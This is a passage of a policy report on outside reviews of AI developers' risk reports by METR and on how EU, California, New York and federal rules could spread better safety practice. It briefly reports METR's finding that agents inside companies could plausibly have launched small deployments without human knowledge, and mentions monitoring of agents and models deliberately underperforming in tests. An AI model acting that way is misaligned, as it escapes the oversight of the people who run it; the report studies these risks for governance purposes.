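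METR also tried to check Anthropic's answers against what its employees believed. Anthropic issued an open call for volunteers and let METR contact staff privately, but METR completed only one interview before publication. It noticed no substantial inconsistencies, though it could not have learned much from one person. METR also could not directly verify Anthropic's estimate of the difference in computing power between one model and the next.

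An earlier draft of METR's review listed six significant and 17 minor issues, and the published version listed three significant and nine minor ones. METR had added some new issues between the two versions, so the drop in the totals probably understates how many of the original issues Anthropic had dealt with. METR agreed with Anthropic's main conclusion that the risk was low.

### A survey of sixteen employees

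Anthropic used the survey about Opus 4.6 again in its broader risk report of February 2026, in a section on AI systems that could carry out research by themselves and might greatly speed up AI development or other dangerous research. Opus 4.6 did so well on most of Anthropic's tests of autonomous work that Anthropic could no longer use them to rule out this danger, so it relied mainly on the 16 survey answers.

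This time METR saw the questions. Employees had to judge how likely it was that Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its tools. The lowest possible answer was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%. If all 16 employees had thought the chance was 40%, they would all have chosen "unlikely", and Anthropic could have reported that nobody expected the model to reach the threshold.

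METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) identifies other weaknesses. The employee survey began with a statement that it would help rule a high risk level in or out, and it referred to capabilities "that we don't expect to see". METR also doubted, based on its earlier trials, that people can accurately judge how much AI helps them. Ruling out full automation did not rule out the danger either, because an AI system might speed up research dramatically while people still chose its direction.

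METR also found a counting error. Five employees had first given a more worrying answer. When Anthropic followed up, one of them never directly answered the question, and Anthropic counted this person as a no. In its original review, METR (2026) treated this as a significant fault, but it dropped the point from an updated version because it expected Anthropic to correct the report. METR saw summaries of the follow-up conversations, not the full exchanges, and found no reason in them to think that Anthropic had put strong pressure on the employees.

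METR nevertheless agreed that the risk was very low. It relied on its own tests and on months of public use without a credible report that Opus 4.6 was automating a dangerous field of research. METR thought that Anthropic had failed to establish the conclusion, and would probably have disagreed with it if it had seen only Anthropic's original evidence.

METR reviewed only one section of the report and did not examine the two on chemical and biological weapons. In August Anthropic disclosed that a classifier, a type of automatic filter, had a gap that went unnoticed for eleven months. ai.rud.is reports that the company then retroactively worsened its rating for known weapons of these kinds. METR might not have found the gap even if it had reviewed those sections, but its approval of one section should not have reassured anybody about the others.

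### A review of four companies at once

METR then tried a design that covered several developers. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, published in May, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each supplied:

- access to their most capable internal models, including the models' unedited chains of thought;
- unpublished information about what those models could do;
- information about how they used and monitored AI internally;
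- information about how fast their AI was improving.

METR combined this with its own tests, public documents and a separate exercise in which a METR staff member had tested Anthropic's monitoring. It wrote a private report for each company, and each company decided which parts of its unpublished information METR could disclose. METR then wrote a public report on all four companies.

The companies had no right to approve the public report. METR sent them a draft a week before the planned publication date as a courtesy, and made only minor edits for accuracy or to add information. METR had less freedom when it reviewed Anthropic's reports that spring, because Anthropic could have stopped it from publishing those reviews.

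The review covered companies rather than individual models. This matters because a developer may use a powerful model internally for months before releasing it, and a review timed to the release would miss that period. METR concluded that AI agents inside the companies could plausibly have started small deployments without human knowledge or permission, but could not have made them highly robust.

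Companies could leave the exercise without METR announcing it, up until they approved the use of their private information. They could also have METR remove or anonymise details about them. METR mentioned these changes only when it considered them highly relevant to its conclusions, which it acknowledges was a subjective judgement, so it left out some interesting details without telling readers.

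### Why METR avoided comparing the companies

METR had evidence from the same month about four rival developers, which is close to ideal for comparing them. But it tried not to invite obvious comparisons of the companies' safety or capabilities, explaining that its work depends on good relations with them.

A ranking was especially risky because companies had the right to leave silently. If METR had announced that it would rank the four companies' monitoring systems, a company that expected to come last could have withdrawn. The next weakest company would then have expected to come last and had the same reason to leave. METR could have ended up with only the companies that had the best monitoring.

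Avoiding comparisons helped METR keep all four companies participating, but it removed much of the pressure to improve. If three of them monitored nearly all of their agents' work and the fourth monitored only a tenth, METR could tell the fourth so in its private report. Customers and regulators reading the public version would know only that practices varied, so they could not press the fourth company to catch up. The other three could not explain their methods to it either, unless they already knew it was behind.

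American nuclear operators compromised by having INPO show its grades for every company to all the chief executives but not to the public. METR could similarly share each company's results on the same questions among the companies, if they agreed and competition law allowed it. Cotra warns that private sharing of evidence between AI companies has been tried and is very difficult in practice.

In its *November 2025 progress report* (2025), METR planned for its risk assessments to feed directly into companies' risk management and governments' tracking of risk. It later tentatively planned to repeat the four-company exercise in late 2026, but on 5 December 2026 its home page did not list a second report among its latest work. The page did list tests of internal monitoring at both Anthropic and OpenAI, which might allow a comparison of the two companies if METR used similar methods at each.

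### Deeper access and heavier redaction

METR's access has varied a good deal, and so has the companies' control over what it publishes.

| Review | What METR could use | The company's control over publication |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's pilot report, October 2025 | Full report, checklist answers, one staff interview | Check for confidential information |
| Claude Opus 4.6, March 2026 | Full report, answers to more than two dozen questions | Redaction and a general veto |
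| Four companies, May 2026 | Internal models and unpublished information | Redaction, anonymity and silent exit, but no veto |
| Misalignment at Anthropic, October 2026 | Anthropic's internal report only | Redaction and a veto |
| Automated research at Anthropic, November 2026 | Private report and extensive other data | Redaction of any unpublished information |

Both reviews from autumn 2026 concerned Anthropic's August risk report. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) describes METR's work as relatively lightweight. Anthropic redacted nothing from the review.

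METR had far more evidence on automated research and reached a more pointed conclusion. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's mid-July models was low, but argued that the models had plausibly already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. This disagreement could matter more in practice than an objection to the wording of an argument, because companies use thresholds to decide when they need to do more.

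Readers could not see most of the evidence behind METR's broader findings. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of what METR had found most informative. Anthropic wanted to remove confidential information that could speed up other AI developers. METR was free to publish its main conclusions about risk and included a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

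Anthropic's reason is understandable, particularly if the evidence would have sped up a dangerous race. But the redactions also kept the evidence from researchers at Anthropic's rivals, the people best able to challenge METR's interpretation. METR acknowledged that much of the evidence had several plausible interpretations and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's were very uncertain about how to combine it. About six weeks earlier, Cotra had argued that evaluators should publish as much of their evidence as possible so that outside scientists could form their own views and also judge the evaluators.

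Anthropic meanwhile announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), published on 15 October, that it had started to give a METR team wider access, like that of its own employees. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), six METR staff received company equipment and office space. Anthropic's employees may share information with them as they would with colleagues.

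Under this arrangement, Anthropic cannot veto METR's publications. Dmytro Syzov (2026), writing for the Ukrainian news site InternetUA, reports that Anthropic can require redactions only in narrow categories set in advance, such as customer data and details of model architecture. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction is justified. Anthropic had more control over the November assessment, in which it could redact any unpublished information.

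### Can a reviewer depend on goodwill?

Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR is not a meaningful check and that its lack of independence is the most serious problem. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of those employees. It refuses payment from the companies but accepts free use of their models for research, which could be worth millions of dollars. Gyges also points out that METR has about 35 employees while Anthropic has thousands.

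Anthropic has compared METR to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks. Gyges rejects the comparison because a bank cannot opt out of supervision, whereas Anthropic can remove METR. This objection seems stronger than the one about social ties, because METR could move to another building or assign staff with no friends at Anthropic, but it would still need Anthropic's permission to enter.

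METR defends the four-company pilot by saying that it had more direct access to unpublished information, and more editorial independence, than earlier outside evaluations had allowed. METR also says that it is funded by donations and discloses conflicts of interest that it cannot remove. It concedes that the pilot was not designed to provide robust accountability and wants clearer standards for what future assessors and the public should see.

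METR has been willing to criticise Anthropic. While Anthropic could still veto the review, METR published its findings that the company had miscounted a survey and had too little evidence for its conclusion. Yet METR agreed with Anthropic about the overall level of risk in the pilot report, for Opus 4.6, and in both reviews of automated research. The risk may really have been low each time, so a better test of METR's independence would be a case in which it thought the risk unacceptable and Anthropic wanted to go ahead.

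METR's account of the four-company review is more concerning. METR sometimes left out an unflattering claim that it could not firmly defend and that mattered little to its main assessment. It also contested redactions only when it thought the matter important enough. Each decision may have been sensible, but they all favoured the companies. The public report therefore likely makes the companies look somewhat better than METR's full evidence would, even if the report's conclusion about risk is correct.

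METR's defence shows that voluntary reviews have improved, but a company can still end them. Using more reviewers might help a little. Anthropic is also working with SecureBio and Accenture and has held early talks with Hugging Face. It says that evaluators should not own shares in a company they assess or depend on it financially or operationally. But if Anthropic chooses the evaluators, it can still prefer lenient ones.

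Somebody other than the company's managers could choose the reviewer. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps govern the company, had the power to request an outside review of the August report but had not done so when the report came out. The trust could choose a stricter reviewer than the managers would. Reviewers' access would be even more secure if the law required it, as several proposals would.

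## How comparison enters laws and company policies

METR and SaferAI can show a developer that a rival has a better practice, but they cannot make the developer adopt it, whereas a law could. The EU, California and New York have made rules for frontier developers that refer to best practice, and Congress is considering more. How far a comparison can change a developer's duties depends on the wording of a few clauses.

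### The EU's "state of the art"

The EU's AI Act puts duties on companies that provide general-purpose AI models, with extra duties for the most advanced models. A Code of Practice, completed in July 2025, sets out one way to meet them. Zacherl's *Code of Practice* (2025) reproduces the full text. Signing is voluntary. Meta declined in 2025, and xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. Companies that don't sign must comply with the Act in some other way, and according to GovAI's *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act*, the Code also informs how the European Commission assesses those alternatives.

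The Commission has been able to enforce these duties through its AI Office since 2 August 2026. According to *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs' Safety Claims* (Martino Lena, 2026), the Office can demand documents, run its own evaluations and request corrective measures. Fines under the Act can reach 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

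The safety chapter uses two standards. Best practice means the methods "accepted amongst providers" as the best available at the time. The state of the art is "the forefront of relevant research, governance, and technology that goes beyond best practice". If only best practice counted, nobody would have to adopt a developer's better method until its competitors had accepted it, and the companies with the weakest methods could keep the standard low by refusing. Under the state of the art, a method that one company or university has shown to be better could raise the standard for everyone.

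Signatories promise to have a state-of-the-art safety framework and to keep it that way. Their model tests and their methods for modelling and estimating risk must also be at least state of the art. The wording on safeguards is looser. Those against misuse must be "appropriate", and best practice, the state of the art or something newer can all qualify, although a recital adds that appropriate measures will often have to match the state of the art. A developer would therefore find it harder to ignore a competitor's improved tests than its improved safeguards.

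The Code's security provisions come closest to requiring a company to adopt a practice or explain why it hasn't. An appendix lists specific protections against theft, such as a register of every device that stores a copy of the model. A company may use a different protection if it achieves the same objective and the company justifies it to the AI Office. However, the drafters chose the list, and improvements that rivals make later are not added automatically.

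The invented developers A and B, whose safety cases differed in how they tested, illustrate how these clauses would apply. A tested a model that still refused dangerous requests. The Code requires companies to minimise the risk of underestimating a model in tests, and it expects test teams to have access, where appropriate, to the version with the fewest safeguards. A would therefore probably have to change its method even without peer review. B gave its testers two days. The Code suggests that at least 20 business days, or four weeks, is appropriate for most evaluations, so B would have to allow much more time or defend its choice. A allowed six weeks, but to hold B to that, somebody would have to establish that six weeks was now the state of the art.

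*Determining the State of the Art in General-Purpose AI Risk Management* (Eder, Oueslati and colleagues, 2026) points out that neither the Act nor the Code specifies which measures qualify as state of the art, how to settle competing claims, or when to update what regulators expect. The paper proposes three criteria: a measure must be technically feasible, its burden must be proportionate to its benefit, and independent experts must be able to check the claims made for it. Anyone could submit evidence, and the AI Office would decide which measures qualify, with help from a panel of scientists. The Future Society, a think tank that helped to write the proposal, also recommends a register of state-of-the-art measures, with restricted access to sensitive details. Developers could then no longer claim that they didn't know about a better method.

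### What the AI Office receives and may share

The Office is well placed to compare safety cases because it receives documents very similar to them. Before putting a model on the EU market, a signatory must send the Office a Model Report that justifies in detail why the model's risks are acceptable and states the conditions under which that justification would fail. The report includes the results of all relevant tests, at least five random samples of the model's inputs and outputs from each test, and any available reports from outside evaluators. Signatories may redact it only where national security law requires. They may send the full report up to 15 business days late if they supply an interim version and the Office considers them to be acting in good faith.

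For its most capable models, a company must normally update the report at least every six months. It must also update the report if it has reason to think its justification no longer holds, for example because test methods have materially improved. A better test at one company could therefore oblige another to revise its safety case, if the second company learned about the test.

The safety chapter contains no clause that directs the Office to compare these reports, and none that provides for publishing what it learns from them. Confidentiality rules in the Act protect the contents. The public gets summaries, and only where publication is necessary to assess or reduce risk. Nothing in the chapter stops officials from reading two reports side by side, however, and they have three ways to pass on a lesson without naming the company that taught it:

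- The Office can issue guidance, and signatories have accepted that the chapter should be read in accordance with it.
- It can send companies information about risks, which they must take into account when they list the dangers of a model.
- It can raise a subject in the Signatory Taskforce, a group of the Code's signatories that the Office chairs. The European Commission describes the group's purpose as coherent application of the Code.

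Guidance is the most powerful of these because it can turn the results of a comparison into a duty without any change to the Code. Suppose the Office read reports from ten companies and found that two had a much better way to detect a model that deliberately underperforms in tests. It could publish guidance that treats the method as state of the art, and the other eight would have to match it or show that their own methods were as good.

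The guidance so far has drawn on other sources. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (October 2026) interprets the commitment on who inside a company is responsible for risk, and offers a detailed checklist based on legal analysis and best practice in other safety-critical industries. The checklist is useful, but it compares AI with other industries and does not identify which AI developer allocates responsibility best.

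The reports may also be hard to compare. GovAI found that developers' evaluations of biological risk differ in their methods, baselines and formats, and that the existing rules leave companies considerable discretion over all three. Martino Lena objects more broadly that developers decide what "safe" means and when to stop testing, and that nobody requires them to disclose these as decisions. She proposes a public taxonomy of such choices, which would make them visible without dictating them. The taxonomy would give the Office common headings for its questions, though a company could disclose a poor choice without changing it.

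Enforcement has barely begun. The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. The Office also has limited staff. When the Code came out, the experts who led the drafting of its safety chapter urged the Commission to enlarge its AI safety unit to 100 people, and warned that nobody at the Office was assigned to follow developments at the frontier.

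Revising the Code itself is slower and less certain. The Office will review it at least every two years, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. Signatories can then decide whether to sign the new version, and they may withdraw at any time. A company that disliked a stricter rule could leave, but the AI Act would still apply to it, and the Office would presumably ask how it met the same duty.

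### California's SB 53

California's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (SB 53), which the governor signed in September 2025, requires large frontier developers to write, implement and publish a safety framework. A developer is "large" if it has annual revenue above $500 million and a model trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025).

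The framework must describe how the company approaches "incorporating national standards, international standards, and industry-consensus best practices". This is the clause that might spread a better practice from one developer to another, but it is weak for two reasons. First, it only requires a company to describe its approach, so a company could comply by explaining that it reads the Frontier Model Forum's reports once a year and adopts what suits it. Second, a practice that only one company follows is not yet a consensus, so the clause doesn't cover the best developer's methods until most of the others have adopted them, and by then the law can add little.

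Under SB 53, California's attorney general can sue a large developer that fails to comply with its own framework, for a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation. An earlier version of the bill set the maximum at $10 million, according to the California State Assembly's analysis of the amendments. Before SB 53, a company could break a published safety promise and suffer only embarrassment, as xAI did when it released Grok 4 without the usual report.

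But a company is fined for breaking its own framework, whatever its rivals have promised. Suppose developer A promises six weeks of attacks by outside testers before each major release, while developer B promises outside testing "where appropriate". If both then allow four weeks, A has broken its framework and may be fined, while B has complied with its own. A's lawyers would have good reason to recommend B's wording next time.

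The law thus gives developers the opposite incentive from the ratings, since SaferAI gives higher marks for firm promises. The strength of the law's incentive is unknown. A fine of $1 million is at most 0.2% of the revenue of any company large enough to face it, so a developer might care more about its reputation. Google DeepMind replaced some firm commitments with softer ones in September 2025, but it published that version a week before the governor signed the bill. Developers also cannot weaken their commitments quietly, because a company that materially changes its framework must publish the new version with a justification within 30 days, though no official has to accept the justification.

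From 2027, SB 53 requires California's Department of Technology to recommend each year whether to update the definitions that determine which models and companies the law covers. Another state office will publish anonymised information about serious incidents. Neither has the job of comparing frameworks, and only the legislature can change the duties. *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025), by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), criticises the law as too hard to update. ARI wants federal agencies to have the power to identify the best practices in companies' commitments and enforce them as minimum standards. Of the proposals for American law discussed here, this one would most directly turn the results of a comparison into legal duties.

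### New York's RAISE Act

New York nearly adopted a different kind of rule. According to ARI, the version of the RAISE Act that the legislature passed in June 2025 required reasonable safeguards and forbade releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophe. Under such a law, a rival's practice would matter even if no statute mentioned it. If three developers had a safeguard and the fourth did not, the attorney general could ask a court whether the fourth had acted reasonably.

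New York's governor signed the bill in December 2025 after negotiating changes, and signed those changes into law on 27 March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The amended text, the New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, drops the reasonableness standard and follows California's model. From 1 January 2027, developers must describe how they incorporate industry-consensus best practices, and a company that breaks its own framework can be fined up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

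Some of New York's differences from California could still help a comparison. A developer must describe "in detail" how it handles each subject, which gives the attorney general an argument against a vague framework. New York is also creating an office in its Department of Financial Services just to implement the Act, and large developers will share the office's cost. As in California, these developers must send the state summaries of their assessments of the risk from internal use of their models, normally every three months. In New York the summaries go to the new office, so the officials who implement the Act will have them from every company.

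From 2028, this office must publish an annual report. The report can include anything the office considers relevant to the safety of frontier models, except trade secrets and other sensitive information. For example, the office could report that four of six developers test a version of their model that does not refuse requests. It must also recommend any changes to the law that it thinks are needed.

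The office can make rules to implement the Act and consider additional reporting requirements, so it could require developers to submit comparable information. Requiring a particular safeguard would be harder, because the Act contains no general duty to have adequate safeguards. New York could therefore produce a good official comparison of developers, but would need new legislation to make the worst of them match the others.

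### Federal proposals

Congress has not passed a law on frontier AI safety. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act on 23 July 2026. *Congress Moves at Tech Pace*, a post on the forum LessWrong, notes that the bill came seven weeks after a discussion draft. The draft would have overridden state laws on AI model development for three years, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. As introduced, the bill included requirements for independent audits and transparency reports, according to the Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*.

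Trahan has since revised it. Transformer, a publication on AI policy, compared the revised bill with two other proposals in *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026). All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws. They offer different routes from comparison to duty:

| Proposal | Main feature | How a rival's better practice might matter |
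|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (revised) | No binding federal safety standards | Auditors or the regulator might notice it, but could not point to a standard that requires it |
| MONITOR Act, from Senator Adam Schiff | Government approval before an advanced model's release | The regulator could ask each applicant why it lacks a safeguard that an earlier applicant had |
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Government evaluators inside companies, and liability for models' unintended actions against third parties | Evaluators could carry lessons between companies |

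The last column is an interpretation, because the outcome would depend on how officials used their powers. The power to approve models gives a regulator the most influence. A regulator that decides on one model after another builds up a record of what is practicable, as Britain's offshore regulator could with its 215 safety cases. But it could also approve each model on that model's evidence alone, without learning from the earlier ones.

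Supporters of the FRONTIER Act see its flexibility as a strength. In statements collected by Capitol Releases, Andrew Freedman of Fathom, an organisation that promotes independent verification of AI, argued that trying to write perfect rules and freeze them in place won't work. Freedman wants a competitive market of verifiers who are accountable for results. They could spread good methods from client to client, but without a common minimum standard, a developer could still choose the verifier with the weakest requirements.

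### How capability thresholds became law

One practice has already travelled from company policy into law: tying safeguards to thresholds of dangerous capability. The table shows the main steps.

| Date | Text | What it did with thresholds |
|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy | Defined safety levels, loosely modelled on those for biology laboratories, with safeguards for each |
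| December 2023 | OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework | Rated models from low to critical risk and barred release above medium, after safeguards |
| May 2024 | Seoul commitments | Sixteen companies promised to set thresholds for intolerable risk |
| July 2025 | EU Code | Required measurable tiers for the main risks, including at least one the model has not reached, and a plan for safeguards at each |
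| September 2025 | SB 53 | Required large developers to publish how they define thresholds and apply safeguards |

METR had promoted such policies from the start, and governments took them up quickly. Shortly before the first AI safety summit, at Bletchley Park in November 2023, the British government published a list of emerging safety processes for companies to consider, and capability thresholds featured prominently. Google DeepMind published its own policy days before the Seoul summit, where publishing such policies became an international commitment.

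Little of this was systematic comparison. By the time of the Seoul summit, only a few companies had a policy of this kind, and none had applied one for a full year. No study had tested whether thresholds reduced risk better than the alternatives, such as a numerical limit on expected deaths or a fixed set of safeguards for every large model. The practice spread because respected companies had adopted it, outside researchers recommended it, and governments needed something concrete that companies would sign.

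Comparison played a larger part once officials began drafting rules. *Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act's GPAI Code of Practice* (Stelling, Yang and colleagues, 2025) went through the third draft of the Code measure by measure and looked for precedents in companies' public documents. It found relevant passages from at least five companies for most measures, which helped to answer the objection that the Code demanded the impossible. But it started from the draft's measures rather than from the companies' practices, and did not work out which practice was best. The Future of Life Institute later compared five companies' policies with the final text in a similar way.

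People also carried the results of comparison into the Code. Markus Anderljung, who co-wrote a 2024 rubric for grading safety frameworks, was a vice-chair of one of the groups that drafted the safety chapter. The drafters took comments from developers, civil society and independent experts over nine months. They required tiers to be measurable, which addresses a weakness that graders had found in company policies. The text includes no reasons for this requirement, so outsiders cannot tell whether the grading prompted it.

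American legislators relied more on how common the practice was. New York's lawmakers observed in the RAISE Act that the major developers had already made published frameworks an industry best practice, and that some developers' disclosures were inconsistent or insufficient. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* likewise describes an emerging consensus on requiring companies to implement and publish safety frameworks. Such a consensus makes a law easier to pass, but it is weak evidence that the practice works, since companies may have adopted thresholds partly because each could set its own.

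The Code and the California and New York laws still let each company set its own risk tiers. The Code requires a signatory to justify its tiers and add a safety margin, and forbids it to proceed with a model whose risk it has not found acceptable, but the company decides what counts as acceptable. California and New York require a company only to describe its tiers. None of the three fixes the level of capability at which a particular safeguard becomes compulsory, so the six cyber thresholds that the Frontier Model Forum collected could lawfully remain different.

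Putting the practice into law made it more durable. Anthropic has dropped its promise to pause unilaterally, but it signed the Code, so in the EU it still has to find a model's risk acceptable before going ahead.

### Clauses that depend on competitors

Several developers' safety frameworks also let the company relax its safeguards if a competitor releases a dangerous model without adequate protection. Regulators call these "marginal-risk" clauses because the company counts only the danger its own model adds to what already exists.

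In a footnote to its October 2024 policy, Anthropic wrote that if another developer passed a capability threshold without equivalent safeguards, it "might decide to lower the Required Safeguards", because its own contribution to the danger would be small. It would then acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to regulate.

OpenAI put a similar clause in the main text of its framework in April 2025, with tighter conditions. OpenAI could lower its own requirements only after rigorously confirming that a rival had released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, and only if the change did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would announce the change publicly and keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's.

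Anthropic went further in February 2026, when it rebuilt its policy around the problem. It argued that if one careful developer paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research at the frontier. It separated what it would do alone from what it thought the whole industry should do. According to *Time*, Anthropic would now delay development only if it believed that it was leading the race and that the risk of catastrophe was significant. *Time* also reported that Anthropic promised to match or surpass competitors' safety efforts. That promise resembles the duty to adopt a better practice, except that Anthropic imposed it on itself and judges its own compliance.

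The companies' reasoning is sound in a few cases. If anyone can already download a model that explains how to make a particular weapon, a filter on a second model barely slows an attacker and inconveniences that model's customers. If one company paused alone, a less careful company could also take over the market.

A clause like OpenAI's causes trouble when several companies adopt it. If it costs an attacker $100,000 to get past company A's safeguards and $50,000 to get past B's, and C then releases an equally capable model that costs $1,000 to break, A and B could each argue that attackers will simply use C's model. They could then cut their own safeguards until they cost slightly more than $1,000 to defeat, and both would still be more protective than C. If C later fixed its model or a government made C withdraw it, attackers could turn to A's and B's weakened models. If the companies instead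 had to adopt the better practice or explain why not, the same comparison would push B and C towards A's level of protection.

OpenAI's condition about overall risk is meant to prevent this, but OpenAI decides whether it has met the condition. It would also have to judge a rival's safeguards without seeing the rival's unpublished evidence, while having a commercial reason to think badly of them. Chris Painter of METR, who had read a draft of Anthropic's 2026 policy, raised a related worry with *Time* that, without firm thresholds, danger might rise gradually and never set off an alarm. He still liked the policy's emphasis on public reporting of risk.

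American state law does little to restrain these clauses. A developer that writes one into its framework can relax its safeguards and still comply with the framework, so the fines in California and New York would not apply. However, New York's definition of catastrophic risk excludes information that people can already get from public sources other than general AI models. A developer therefore cannot use this exclusion to dismiss a danger just because a competitor's model already provides the same help.

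The EU's AI Office was firmer at a Signatory Taskforce meeting on 17 July 2026, where it told companies to use marginal-risk clauses only in exceptional circumstances and with appropriate safeguards. This account comes from two CADE reports, *EU GPAI taskforce discusses systemic risks and copyright transparency* and *Fourth GPAI Signatory Taskforce meeting discusses AI safety and copyright obligations*. Neither report defines an exceptional circumstance or names a company whose clause went too far.

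The Code contains a narrow version of the same idea. A company need not follow the commitment on protecting a model from theft if the model is less capable than one anybody can already download. Outsiders can check whether the downloadable model exists and test what it can do. The exemption covers only security, where the reasoning is strongest because a thief gains little by stealing a model worse than a free one. The companies' clauses are much broader. They also cover safeguards against misuse, and they depend on facts about a rival that usually only the rival knows.
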